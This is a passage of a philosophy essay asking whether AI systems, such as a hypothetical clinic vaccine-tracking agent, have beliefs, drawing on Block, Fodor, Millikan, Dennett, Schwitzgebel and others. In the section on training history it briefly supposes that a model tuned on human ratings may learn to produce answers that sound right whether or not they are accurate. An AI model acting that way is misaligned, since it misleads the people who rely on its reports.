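3. The doctor types a message. The machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with exactly that message, and sends the reply that comes next in it.
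4. The doctor types again. The machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, sends the next reply, and carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many replies. Suppose that each of the doctor's messages is ten words long, and that only ten different words would make sense at each place in the message. The doctor could then send 10¹⁰, or ten billion, different messages. If the machine stores one reply for each sequence of messages the doctor might have sent, it needs (10¹⁰)ⁿ entries for its *n*th reply.

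| Exchange | Entries needed for that reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ |

By the eighth exchange, perhaps five minutes into the doctor's conversation, the table needs about as many entries as there are estimated to be atoms in the observable universe. But the argument requires only that such a machine be possible. It would tell the doctor that twelve vials remain, and it would change its answer if she wrote that somebody had dropped ten of them. Yet it only finds its place in the table and copies out the next line, and Block, as Pelczar notes, credits it with the intelligence of a toaster.

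If Block is right, pure behaviourism is false, because the machine has every disposition to converse that an intelligent person has and still isn't intelligent. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing. If so, a behaviourist can also deny that the machine is intelligent. But this reply has to identify something in what the machine would type that shows it isn't intelligent, and Block designed the example to rule that out.

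The example doesn't refute functionalism, at least if the role of a belief includes internal processes. The nurse's belief about the vials is a single state that makes her answer "twelve", keeps her from ordering more, and would make her stare if she opened the refrigerator and found two. If she forgot the count, all of this would change together. The programmers of the lookup table wrote out each of these responses separately. Someone could delete the entry in which the doctor asks for the count without changing the entry in which she asks whether to order more. Lewis's method requires a state x that both causes the answer and combines with a desire y to cause an order, and the table has no such state.

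One might still propose that x is a restriction on the machine's search. After a report of twelve vials, the machine searches only the stored conversations that contain such a report, and perhaps this restriction is the belief. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue in reply that the state governing a lookup machine's early responses contributes in the wrong way to the state governing its later ones, since people wrote nearly everything down in advance and only the active place in the table changes.

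Pelczar thinks this proves too little. He describes a version with a whole human body, in which surgeons have replaced the brain with a computer full of spreadsheets. Each row lists a sensory input, an output to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. The computer needs many sheets because with only one it would always respond to the same input in the same way and could never learn. Which sheet is open depends on everything that has happened so far, so earlier states do shape later ones. To test whether writing everything in advance matters, Pelczar imagines that before he was born, a demon wrote down every possible state of his brain in a notebook. That plainly wouldn't stop him thinking. He then supposes that his brain has no power to change itself, and that at each moment the demon consults the notebook and puts the brain into its next state. Pelczar judges that he would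 still have all his beliefs, so he grants beliefs to the spreadsheet creature too. A functionalist who cares about causal relations can reject his judgment about the demon case, since the brain's states no longer cause one another there.

If the table has no beliefs, then one way of processing information isn't enough for belief, but that doesn't show that only ours is. The clinic agent doesn't work like the table. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The agent also passes the test that the table fails. If someone changes "twelve" to "two" in its notes, its answer to the doctor and its decision about ordering both change. To exclude the agent, a structuralist has to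 require something closer to the organisation of a human brain. Many of the philosophers Pelczar calls mainstream functionalists do require this, down to the level of individual neurons. They agree that the lookup creature isn't similar enough, but they disagree about how much similarity would be.

### Format and the language of thought

Jerry Fodor argued that we think in an inner code, which he called the language of thought. On this hypothesis, the nurse's belief that twelve vials remain involves something like a sentence in her head, and the part that stands for vials also appears in her other thoughts about vials. Fodor used the hypothesis to explain why someone who can think that the nurse trusts the doctor can also think that the doctor trusts the nurse. The two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. The hypothesis would also explain how people with a limited number of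 concepts keep having new thoughts.

Having an inner sentence is not enough for belief, because the doctor's hope that twelve vials remain would contain the same sentence. Philosophers mark the difference by saying that a sentence is in the "belief box" when someone believes it and in another box when they hope it is true. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, trace the metaphor to Stephen Schiffer and say that Fodor did most to develop it. They don't much like it themselves, because it suggests that each of us keeps all our beliefs in one place, whereas the boxes stand only for different ways of using a sentence. They think people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another for years. For example, Lewis said he had once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the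 two were roughly parallel.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that structured inner representations can explain how human beliefs behave, whereas dispositions to act and feel can't. Some of their evidence comes from a card-sorting task. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions select the same cards. If a belief about the task is an inner sentence, the difference makes sense, because the second sentence contains two negations that the sorter must work through. A dispositionalist can say that the second group has a disposition to sort slowly, but this only restates the result.

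In another experiment, on inference, subjects read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a "3" too briefly for them to notice it. The subjects became quicker to respond to "8", but flashing "8" did not make them quicker to respond to "3". An association between the two numbers would presumably work in both directions, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies a rule to the form of the sentence without the person being aware of it.

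They also rely on social psychology. In 1959, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs, and then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those paid one dollar later said that they had liked the task more. The usual explanation is that a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so having lied clashed with their belief that they were decent people, and they got rid of the discomfort by coming to believe that the task hadn't been so bad. In the "sleeper effect", people reject a claim because they distrust its source, but over the following weeks they forget the source and begin to believe the claim. It is hard to see why a disposition that nobody exercises should grow stronger by itself.

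The cards and the flashed numbers are evidence about the format of beliefs. The knobs and the sleeper effect are evidence only that beliefs are inner states with regular causes and effects, and they would fit equally well if those states were more like maps than sentences. The next section covers the reply from Schwitzgebel, the paper's main target, along with his own account of belief.

Even if all of this is right, it may show only how humans believe things, and not what belief is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that we should take belief to be whatever our best explanations of it describe, but those are explanations of human belief. The best explanation of how people see things at different distances mentions a lens that changes shape. Fish focus by moving the lens backwards and forwards, and they see too. The experiments therefore support a condition on every believer only if there is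 a reason to think that belief is unlike sight in this respect. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can offer one because they are psychofunctionalists, who take the role of belief from the science of belief. A critic can still ask why that science should be limited to humans.

In one way the clinic agent meets the format requirement better than anyone, because its record of the count is a sentence we can read, with a word for twelve and a word for vials. But a shopping list also consists of words, so the format can't be sufficient for belief. The agent must also use the sentence as a believer would, and by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standards it does so only in part. It draws conclusions from the entry, but the entry won't become more persuasive by staying in the file, and as far as anyone can tell the agent feels no discomfort when a second nurse contradicts the entry.

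Whether the network that reads the file has a language of thought is still in dispute. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to recombine ideas as we do, or succeed only by imitating a system of symbols. Millière and Buckner review recent tests of transformers, the type of network inside current language models. Transformers were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar kinds of sentence. On the standard tests they failed almost completely with kinds of sentence that were new to them, such as ones with more phrases nested inside one another, though later work attributes much of this failure to quirks in how the tests were written. Researchers have also found networks that track which property goes with which object by attaching a kind of label to both. A later section covers how researchers look for representations in a model.

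### History, Swampman and selection

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing beside it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact copy of him. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house and greets his friends in English. Davidson said Swampman could not recognise the friends, since it had never met them, and he did not think it had any thoughts at all. He held that what our words and thoughts are about depends on our past dealings with the things themselves.

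Ruth Millikan reached a similar conclusion from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped their owners survive and leave descendants with hearts. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why we call it defective. Similarly, Millikan argues that we have the mechanisms that form and use beliefs because, often enough in the past, the beliefs they formed matched how things were and so helped our ancestors act successfully. Swampman has no ancestors, so on her account its inner states have no functions and none of them is a belief.

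This view is attractive because it explains how a belief can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the standard example of a frog in which flies, and occasionally bees, cause a certain state of the nervous system. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees, and the frog could never make a mistake. But if selection favoured the state because it helped frogs catch flies, then its function is to indicate flies, and it is in error when a bee causes it. Similarly, when the nurse miscounts eleven vials as twelve, we want to say that she has a false belief about how many there are, not a true belief about how many there seemed to be.

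Most people still find it hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs, since it could cook your dinner and argue with you about Davidson. Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what beliefs in fact are, not a description of what we would be inclined to say about imaginary creatures. On her view, an accidental double is no more a counterexample to that theory than a liquid that merely looks like water is a counterexample to chemistry.

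The clinic agent does have a history, since its developers repeatedly adjusted its weights and kept the adjustments that improved its output. This is not natural selection, because no population of networks competes to leave offspring, but Millikan allows that learning can give things functions too. It is less clear what training selected for. Patrick Butlin has argued that predicting the next token is the wrong kind of task, since it rewards a network for predicting text correctly rather than for representing the world correctly. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the later stages of training make up for this. When developers tune a model on people's judgements of its answers, they favour internal states that help it to produce accurate statements, so those states may acquire the function of representing the facts. But if the people judging the answers reward those that sound right,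 the states' function is to produce answers that sound right, whether or not they are accurate.

Nothing in training concerned this particular refrigerator, but the agent's entry could still get its function from a general capacity for keeping track of what people report. Similarly, on Millikan's account, the function of the mechanism that produces honeybee dances is what allows a dance to indicate a patch of flowers that no bee has danced about before. A history requirement concerns where a mechanism came from, not how it works, so the agent might meet it without resembling a brain. The requirement has the odd consequence that if a disk fault happened to produce exactly the agent's weights, the resulting system would have no beliefs, even though it would do everything the agent does.

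### Lieto's functional and structural models

Antonio Lieto, who studies computer models of cognition at the University of Salerno, treats similarity as a matter of degree, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as all or nothing. For him, a functional model produces the same results as a natural system by whatever means work. A structural model is also consistent with what we know about how the natural system produces them. No model is completely structural, because a model that was would be a replica. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), which Lieto co-wrote, cites the remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one.

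The paper criticises claims about Centaur, a language model that its makers trained further on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices very well, and its makers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues accuse them of an "ascription fallacy", which means inferring that a system works by human-like means because its results are human-like.

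They use Lieto's Minimal Cognitive Grid to measure how far Centaur falls short. The grid grades a system on how much of its structure matches the human mechanism, how many kinds of task it covers, and how closely its performance, including its mistakes, matches ours. They apply it to the "two-step task", in which a player first picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to one planet but goes to the other about three times in ten. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, and each alien's chance of giving treasure slowly changes. They derive four features of the human mechanism from research on how people play, and give each a weight.

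| Feature of the human mechanism | Weight | Does Centaur have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts itself a little after each outcome | 1/3 | No, its weights stay fixed |
| Works out the value of a rocket from where it is likely to lead | 1/3 | No |
| Keeps the first choice in mind until the outcome | 1/6 | Yes |
| Holds only three or four items, which fade | 1/6 | No |

The structural score *S* is the sum of the weights of the features that the system has, which is 1/6 for Centaur. The functional score is 1 − *S*. The functional score divided by the structural score, with 0.01 added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, is about 4.7, and anything above 1 counts as mainly functional. On a scale from 0 to 1, Centaur scores 0.17 for structure, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for performance. Structure counts for half of the overall score and the other two for a quarter each, which gives 0.42. Changing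 the weights by up to 30 per cent gives overall scores between 0.32 and 0.51.

The numbers look more exact than the judgements they are based on. Da Pelo and colleagues say Centaur lacks the second feature because its network computes each choice in a single pass and has no explicit record of where the rockets tend to go. They infer this from the design, and somebody who examined the activations might find that the network does represent those chances. The paper also reports that ordinary language models, given information about the task's rewards but no special training, predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur. When the researchers removed the information about the reward on the current trial, two of these models did hardly better than chance. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that models can predict people's choices well without special training.

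Even if the low score for structure is right, it doesn't follow that Centaur or the clinic agent has no beliefs. The paper's main claim is that a system which doesn't share our mechanisms can't explain how we think, just as an aeroplane can't show us how birds stay in the air. But an aeroplane still flies, and to conclude that these systems have no beliefs, we would have to add that a system can have beliefs only if it could explain ours. Nothing in the grid supports that premise. The paper does say that current systems don't qualify as cognitive on a structural notion of cognition, which is true but leaves open whether to adopt that notion. Much of what the paper calls functionalism is only the matching of inputs and outputs, so a functionalist who cares about internal roles could accept nearly all of its complaints about Centaur.

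### The charge of anthropocentrism

Millière and Rathkopf call the step from "different from us" to "not the real thing" mechanistic chauvinism. Someone is guilty of it if, whenever a language model does as well as people by a different method, she takes the difference itself as evidence that the model lacks real competence. They think competence depends instead on whether the method is general and flexible. In their example, a model that had memorised an enormous list of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't on the list. A model that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no human being adds in that way.

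Millière and Rathkopf consider an obvious defence of measuring models against humans, which is that humans are our only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and the models learned from human text. They agree that we have to start from ourselves. But they borrow Ali Boyle's idea that a human capacity can tell us what to search for without dictating what every instance must be like. The search might even turn up capacities we have no word for yet. In the clinic, this would mean asking how the agent keeps track of the stock and how far its method extends to new situations, and not marking it down because its notes, unlike human memories, don't fade.

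A structuralist can reply that addition is a convenient example, because being able to add only requires getting the right answers to all sorts of sums for the right sort of reason, whereas belief may require more. Shevlin's example of mental imagery showed that some of our mental concepts do depend on mechanism, and it isn't prejudice to say that people who solve the rotation puzzles without images lack the imagery that others use. Nor is it prejudice to start from the samples we have. People first applied the word "gold" to lumps they found, then chemists discovered what those lumps had in common, and pyrite turned out not to be gold despite its glitter. In the same way, a structuralist might start from the beliefs of people and other animals, find out what produces them, and reserve the word "belief" for states with that source. Millière and Rathkopf themselves look at the mechanism when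 they reject the memorised list.

I think this is the best answer available to the structuralist, but it leaves her with work to do.

The structuralist has to say what the common mechanism is, and samples do not always have just one. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and jewellers went on calling both jade. If the nurse, an infant and an octopus all form beliefs by the same kind of process, the structuralist can ask whether the agent has that process too. The more creatures she includes, the more general the process will have to be. If it amounts to having a stored state that many different actions draw on, and that changes when the evidence does, the agent's entry about the vials may well qualify.

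## Accounts that look only at dispositions and behaviour

Some philosophers think that what a creature believes depends only on how it behaves or would behave, and perhaps on what it would feel. Unlike structuralists, they don't need to find a mechanism that all believers share, so they could reach a verdict on the clinic agent without examining its network.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour as rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett came to it by asking how we predict what things will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from the state of its circuits, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. She could also take the design stance and assume that the program will do what it was designed to do. In practice she assumes that the computer wants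 to win and knows where the pieces are, so she expects a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

The doctor predicts the clinic agent in the same way. She assumes that it wants to keep the clinic supplied and that it thinks twelve vials remain, so she expects it not to place an order today. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini). Whether language models behave rationally enough for the strategy to work is an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder have tested it, and a later section discusses it.

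Dennett argued that the stance captures real patterns and is not only a convenient shortcut. He imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Earth but would miss these patterns. In a passage reproduced on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he says that an Earthling's prediction of what people will do, based on their beliefs and desires, would look like a marvel to anyone who lacked the strategy. The clinic agent shows such a pattern too. It orders more whether the nurse writes "we're down to two" or "ten of them broke this morning", and an engineer who followed the two calculations number by number might not see why both end in an order.

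Thermostats are a harder problem, because Dennett sometimes took the intentional stance even towards them, as *Dennett's Ark* reports in the London Review of Books. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the usual defence, that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat fails this test because "it closes the circuit below 18 degrees" already covers everything it does, and a plain stock-control program fails for the same reason. The clinic agent does better, because knowing that its model produces likely text doesn't tell the doctor whether the agent will order vaccine.

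Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker whose language was completely unknown to her. She can't tell what his words mean without some idea of what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson proposed that she assume the speaker is largely rational and largely right about his surroundings, and work out his meanings and beliefs together. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what the speaker believes.

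Davidson's version is more demanding than Dennett's. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, it led him to conclude that only creatures that communicate with others can think, which rules out dogs. The clinic agent does communicate. But Davidson also thought that our thoughts are about particular things because we and other people respond to those things together, and the agent responds only to messages about the vials. He denied that Swampman has thoughts, even though it behaves just as a thinker would, so he did not consider present behaviour sufficient for thought.

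A skilled puppeteer can also make a marionette behave as if it had beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that it has none because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They deny beliefs to characters in novels and to Microsoft for the same reason, since some employee has to think about and carry out everything Microsoft does. This reason does not apply to the clinic agent, because nobody decided that it should order nothing today. But the reason concerns the causes of behaviour, so an interpretationist who accepts it is no longer looking only at behaviour.

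### Curry's comparison with colour

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that philosophers have conflated the beliefs that people attribute to one another in everyday life with the inner states that some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of the mind. He calls the first "attitudes of belief" and the second "cognitive states of belief". He thinks interpretationism is true of the attitudes, whatever science finds about the inner states.

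Curry uses colour as his model. A surface reflects a certain percentage of the light at each wavelength, which physicists can measure without anyone looking. But two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different people. In the 2010s a photograph of a striped dress became famous because about 60 per cent of people saw the stripes as white and gold and about 30 per cent saw them as blue and black. Curry concludes that the colours we see belong to objects only in relation to perceivers, much as wood is nutritious for termites but not for us.

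For belief, Curry describes three people in a café. Mo, the barista, pours a French roast at 196°F into a mug. Delia is thinking about work but warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that the coffee is very hot. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. Their inner states differ, since Mo represents the roast and the temperature, while Roger calls every cup a mug and doesn't know that there are kinds of coffee. Their dispositions differ too, since only Mo is likely to feel proud of the temperature and only Roger is likely to be frightened of every cup in the room. Curry thinks they share a belief because each fits, well enough, the model of that belief that people use to interpret one another.

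Curry accepts an uncomfortable consequence of this view. He imagines two acquaintances of a deeply unhappy woman, Ella. Both know all her dispositions and predict her behaviour equally well, but one thinks she believes that she ought to end her life, while the other has a theory on which nobody ever believes that. According to Curry, she has the belief for one and lacks it for the other, and neither interpretation is uniquely correct. Most of us would rather say that one of the acquaintances is wrong. Curry admits that the second acquaintance's theory may be a poor account of what moves people, but he answers that everyday beliefs depend on how people actually interpret one another, just as colours depend on eyes that miss much of the spectrum.

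The distinction is useful even to someone who rejects that consequence. The doctor's everyday remark that the agent thinks twelve vials remain could be true even if nothing inside the agent resembles the state a psychologist would find in the nurse. A structuralist could accept this and say that her own claim was always about the inner state.

### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

Schwitzgebel gives the name "superficialism" to any view on which belief depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe, as opposed to deeper facts about brains or cognitive architecture. Interpretationism qualifies. So does his own view, a form of dispositionalism, but he counts more as part of the surface. On his account, to believe something is to have a pattern of dispositions of three kinds:

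- Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to act and speak. The nurse would say "twelve" if the doctor asked.
- Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences. She would feel surprised if she opened the refrigerator and found two vials.
- Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states. If she heard that fifteen patients were coming, she would conclude that the clinic was three vials short.

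These dispositions hold only when nothing interferes, and nobody could list them completely. Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will normally refuse to wear them, but she might put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor. Wearing them for that reason fits the belief as well as refusing does, and people who understand the belief can see this without having learned a rule for such cases.

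Schwitzgebel's first argument for superficialism appeals to our judgements about cases. He imagines an alien whose inner architecture is as different from ours as it could be. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would buy a pair only as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. He expects most of us to say that the alien believes the dungarees are hideous. He then imagines a creature with our architecture that has no tendency to avoid the dungarees, to think badly of their wearers or to agree with a friend who calls them hideous, even though nothing is suppressing these reactions. It seems wrong to say that this creature finds them hideous.

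The alien is a good counterexample to the view that belief requires nerve cells. It proves less about architecture in general, because the alien must have all the right dispositions, and nobody knows how much an architecture with those dispositions could differ from ours. Perhaps nothing could react to dungarees in so many fitting ways without a stored state that all the reactions draw on. The alien also feels horror, so the case doesn't settle whether a system that feels nothing can have beliefs.

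Schwitzgebel's second argument is practical. Suppose we reserve the word "belief" for people with the usual architecture. Trina has that architecture, and she believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan would act, think and feel just as she does, but his architecture is different, so we say that he "schmelieves" that they are hideous. We would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and Schwitzgebel offers "lululieve". We would use it for new acquaintances, whose architecture we don't know, and when choosing birthday presents. Since we would use it in nearly every case where we now use "believe", he concludes that it is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

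The argument shows that a common word would be useful, but "belief" might still be a narrower word. "Sweetener" is a useful word for both sugar and saccharin, yet saccharin isn't sugar, and the difference matters to a diabetic, for instance. A structuralist would need some purpose for which it matters whether Trina or Jordan is the one who believes. Schwitzgebel has made this difficult by stipulating that they are alike in everything they would do, think and feel. The clinic agent's dispositions, by contrast, match the nurse's only in part, and knowing how the agent works helps the doctor guess what it will do in situations that nobody has tried.

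He also compares beliefs with personality traits. To be an extravert is to tend to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Neuroscientists might discover what produces this pattern in human brains, but a creature with the same pattern and a different brain would be just as extraverted. The comparison is persuasive for one of Schwitzgebel's examples, the belief that your children's happiness matters more than their grades, which may affect a parent's whole life. It is less persuasive for the nurse's belief about the vials, which came from one look into the refrigerator and could end with one message. Schwitzgebel can answer that some dispositions also come and go in a moment, as when a match gets wet and will no longer light. He would still have to explain how a pattern of dispositions can be true or false, as a belief can, and the comparison doesn't help because extraversion is neither.

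Schwitzgebel also answers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's charge that it is unscientific to leave inner states out of an account of belief. He does not object to research on those states, but he says it yields a science of human beings, or of mammals. In his view, an account of belief in general should be able to cover aliens and future AI systems. He adds that treating beliefs as stored items leads to false puzzles, such as how many of them a person has. For example, we would have to ask whether the nurse who counted twelve vials also stored the belief that there are more than eleven, and another that there are more than ten.

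A dispositionalist can even accept their explanation of the card-sorting experiment. He would say that the belief is the disposition, and that the inner sentence explains why people have that disposition, just as a glass's molecular structure explains why it is fragile.

### Whether cognitive dispositions bring structure back in

The nurse's disposition to conclude that the clinic is three vials short is a disposition to enter another mental state. If mental states of that sort are inner states with causes and effects, Schwitzgebel seems to have put structure back into belief. He replies that the cognitive terms are placeholders, which Lewis's method could eliminate all at once. Applied to the nurse, part of the result might look like this:

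∃x ∃z (someone in x says "twelve" when asked about the stock; learning that fifteen patients are coming moves someone from x alone to x and z together; and someone in z says "three short", orders more vaccine and feels a twinge of worry)

The letter x replaces the belief about the stock, and z replaces the belief about the shortage. Only speech, action and feeling remain on the surface. Schwitzgebel says the surface does not include neural states or low-level functional architecture.

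The formula still includes the claim that x and z exist, which we can read in two ways. On the first reading, the nurse must have distinct internal states, one of which helps to cause the other. A system could then have all the right outward dispositions but lack the belief because it was organised wrongly, which is what many people conclude about Block's lookup-table machine. On the second reading, x and z are only a compact way of describing what she would do and feel at each stage. A lookup-table machine with matching feelings would then have beliefs, and cognitive dispositions would add nothing to the other two kinds. Schwitzgebel describes cognitive dispositions as transitional placeholders, which favours the second reading. Someone who finds it absurd that such a machine could have beliefs will prefer the first, which turns superficialism into functionalism with a coarse role. This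 requires more internal structure than the word "superficial" suggests, though much less than a structuralist demands.

### Conscious experience

Most functionalists about belief leave consciousness out of their accounts, but Schwitzgebel includes it. He asks us to imagine someone who behaves exactly as if she found plaid dungarees hideous but who, whenever she sees a pair, feels secret delight or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. Few people would be confident that she believes they are hideous. If someone has the right feelings but does nothing because she is paralysed, we readily say that she has the belief. If she feels passionately sure of something but has no inclination to say it or act on it, though nothing prevents her, we don't know whether to say that she believes it. People also disagree about whether a being that behaves normally but has no experience at all has beliefs.

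Schwitzgebel concludes from cases like these that a system with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case of a believer, because it would have one important part of the pattern and lack another. He requires only dispositions to have experiences, so the nurse still believes that twelve vials remain while she talks about something else at lunch. The clinic agent would need to be capable of something like surprise when the count turned out to be wrong. Schwitzgebel expects no agreement about whether AI systems have such experiences, because every test for consciousness will depend on assumptions that somebody can reasonably reject. This is in tension with his own definition, because if superficial facts are the ones we can readily observe, then an AI system's experiences, supposing it has any, are among the least superficial facts.

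Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the requirement is poorly motivated. They distinguish "wide" dispositionalism, which includes phenomenal dispositions, from "narrow" dispositionalism, which doesn't. On Robert Stalnaker's narrow theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it, and your other beliefs, were true. If the clinic agent has a desire to keep the clinic supplied, ordering nothing is such an act, because it would satisfy that desire if twelve vials remained. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that adding cognitive dispositions is enough to answer the objections to behaviourism, and they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that adding phenomenal ones explains anything more. They also think that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know its members had beliefs while still unsure whether they were conscious.

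Their criticism is aimed at a paper that Schwitzgebel published in 2002, and he has since given a reason for including conscious experience in belief. He says we care about what our friends silently think and feel as well as what they do, so our word for belief should cover both. That is a fair description of our interests, but we also care whether our friends have good grounds for what they believe, and nobody infers that a groundless belief is only partly a belief. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would assume the aliens were conscious, as we do with strangers, and that our confidence about their beliefs rests on this assumption. We can test this by imagining that we discover they feel nothing. Some people would then stop using the word "belief" for the aliens and others would keep it, so the original disagreement would remain. Schwitzgebel himself has no strong objection to a superficialism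 about behaviour alone, and he suspects that insisting on consciousness may soon look old-fashioned.

### Belief* and the clinic agent

Schwitzgebel proposes a new concept for talking about AI systems in the meantime, belief*, which is belief without any requirement of conscious experience. A system believes* something if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. He lists five conditions for saying that a language model believes* something. The table applies them to the clinic agent and the twelve vials.

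| Condition | In the clinic |
|---|---|
| It consistently says so when asked directly | It answers "twelve" however the doctor words the question |
| It often says so when the matter is relevant to something else it is writing | It mentions the twelve vials when it drafts the weekly report |
| It rarely denies it, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know | It doesn't write that the refrigerator is empty or that nobody has counted |
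| It commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it writes next | Told of fifteen patients, it says that the clinic is three short |
| These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence comes in | It gives the same answer tomorrow, and changes it when the nurse sends a correction |

The agent, as described so far, meets all five conditions. Real systems have often failed to. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and arrived at cobalt. He also found that OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He concluded that these models probably had no beliefs* on either subject, though he found their answers very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Both models are now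 well out of date, so his results illustrate how to use the conditions but are weak evidence about current systems. If the clinic agent failed a condition, it would probably be the one in the last row. If the doctor wrote "Are you sure? I thought it was ten", and the agent agreed with her at once, it would be hard to say that it had believed* anything about the number.

Schwitzgebel also suggests borrowing the false-belief test from developmental psychology. Suppose someone moves a nursing robot's pills while the robot is out of the room. If the robot goes back to the old drawer and then asks whether anybody has moved the pills, it will be natural to say that it thought they were still there. Similarly, suppose a visitor takes ten of the twelve vials in the refrigerator without telling anyone, and the agent goes on answering "twelve" and orders nothing. To explain this, we have to mention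 how many vials the agent takes there to be, because the actual number, two, can't explain it.

None of the conditions has a sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel considers this an advantage, because the same is true of human beliefs, and he recommends attributing a belief* whenever that is good enough for the purpose at hand. The conditions are also lenient. Block's lookup-table machine could meet all of them for the length of its conversation, at least if moving to a new place in the table counts as entering a new state. Anyone who agrees with Block about that machine will think that a system can have beliefs* without being close to having beliefs.

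Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop the asterisk. Systems like his nursing robot would be perfect examples of believers* and at best in-between cases of believers, but "believes" is easier to say, and over time the new use will come to seem literal. To some extent this has begun. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, note that people already attribute beliefs to robots, though it is unclear how real they take these beliefs to be. If the word does change its meaning, the question that divides structuralists and functionalists will remain, and people will need another word to discuss it.

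### Posłajko's anti-realism

Krzysztof Posłajko holds that beliefs exist but are not real. In *Unreal Beliefs*, an introduction to a set of papers on his book of the same name, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski explain that beliefs exist, on his view, in the sense that we can truly say people have them. They aren't real because they don't form a natural kind, a class that science could discover things about. His view applies to the nurse's beliefs as much as to any machine's.

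Posłajko (2026), in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, compares valves with predators. Valves come in many types and have little in common beyond the job that defines them, whereas predators seem to share many properties besides hunting. He thinks people who believe the same thing are more like valves. For example, two people may both believe that the sea is cold, but one refuses to swim and the other, who likes cold water, goes in. Very little follows from the belief alone, so a science of that belief would have little to discover. He allows that new evidence could change his mind.

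Posłajko holds that beliefs have no hidden essence, but he thinks it would be too hasty to accept artificial believers on that basis, since a superficialist should be able to say that something only seems to have beliefs. Even Dennett, who had long defended the idea of artificial believers, called language models "counterfeit people" in 2023. Posłajko proposes, in what he describes as a preliminary suggestion, that we look at how rich a system's dispositions are. He imagines a robot that is roughly a chatbot combined with a robotic vacuum cleaner. It answers questions, argues for its answers and steers itself towards goals that others have set, but it has no motives or plans of its own. Posłajko doubts that it is a true believer. He also thinks we should ask whether calling such robots believers would serve our social and moral aims.

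The clinic agent would probably fail Posłajko's test, because the clinic gave it its only goal. But it isn't clear what counts as an independent motive. If it is a motive that nobody else gave the system, the test depends on the system's history, which superficialists have agreed to ignore. If Posłajko means having many goals, which can conflict and which the system can revise, the test is still about dispositions, and a more elaborate agent could pass it. It is also doubtful that belief requires this much, since a patient with severe apathy may make no plans for weeks and still believe that it is Tuesday.

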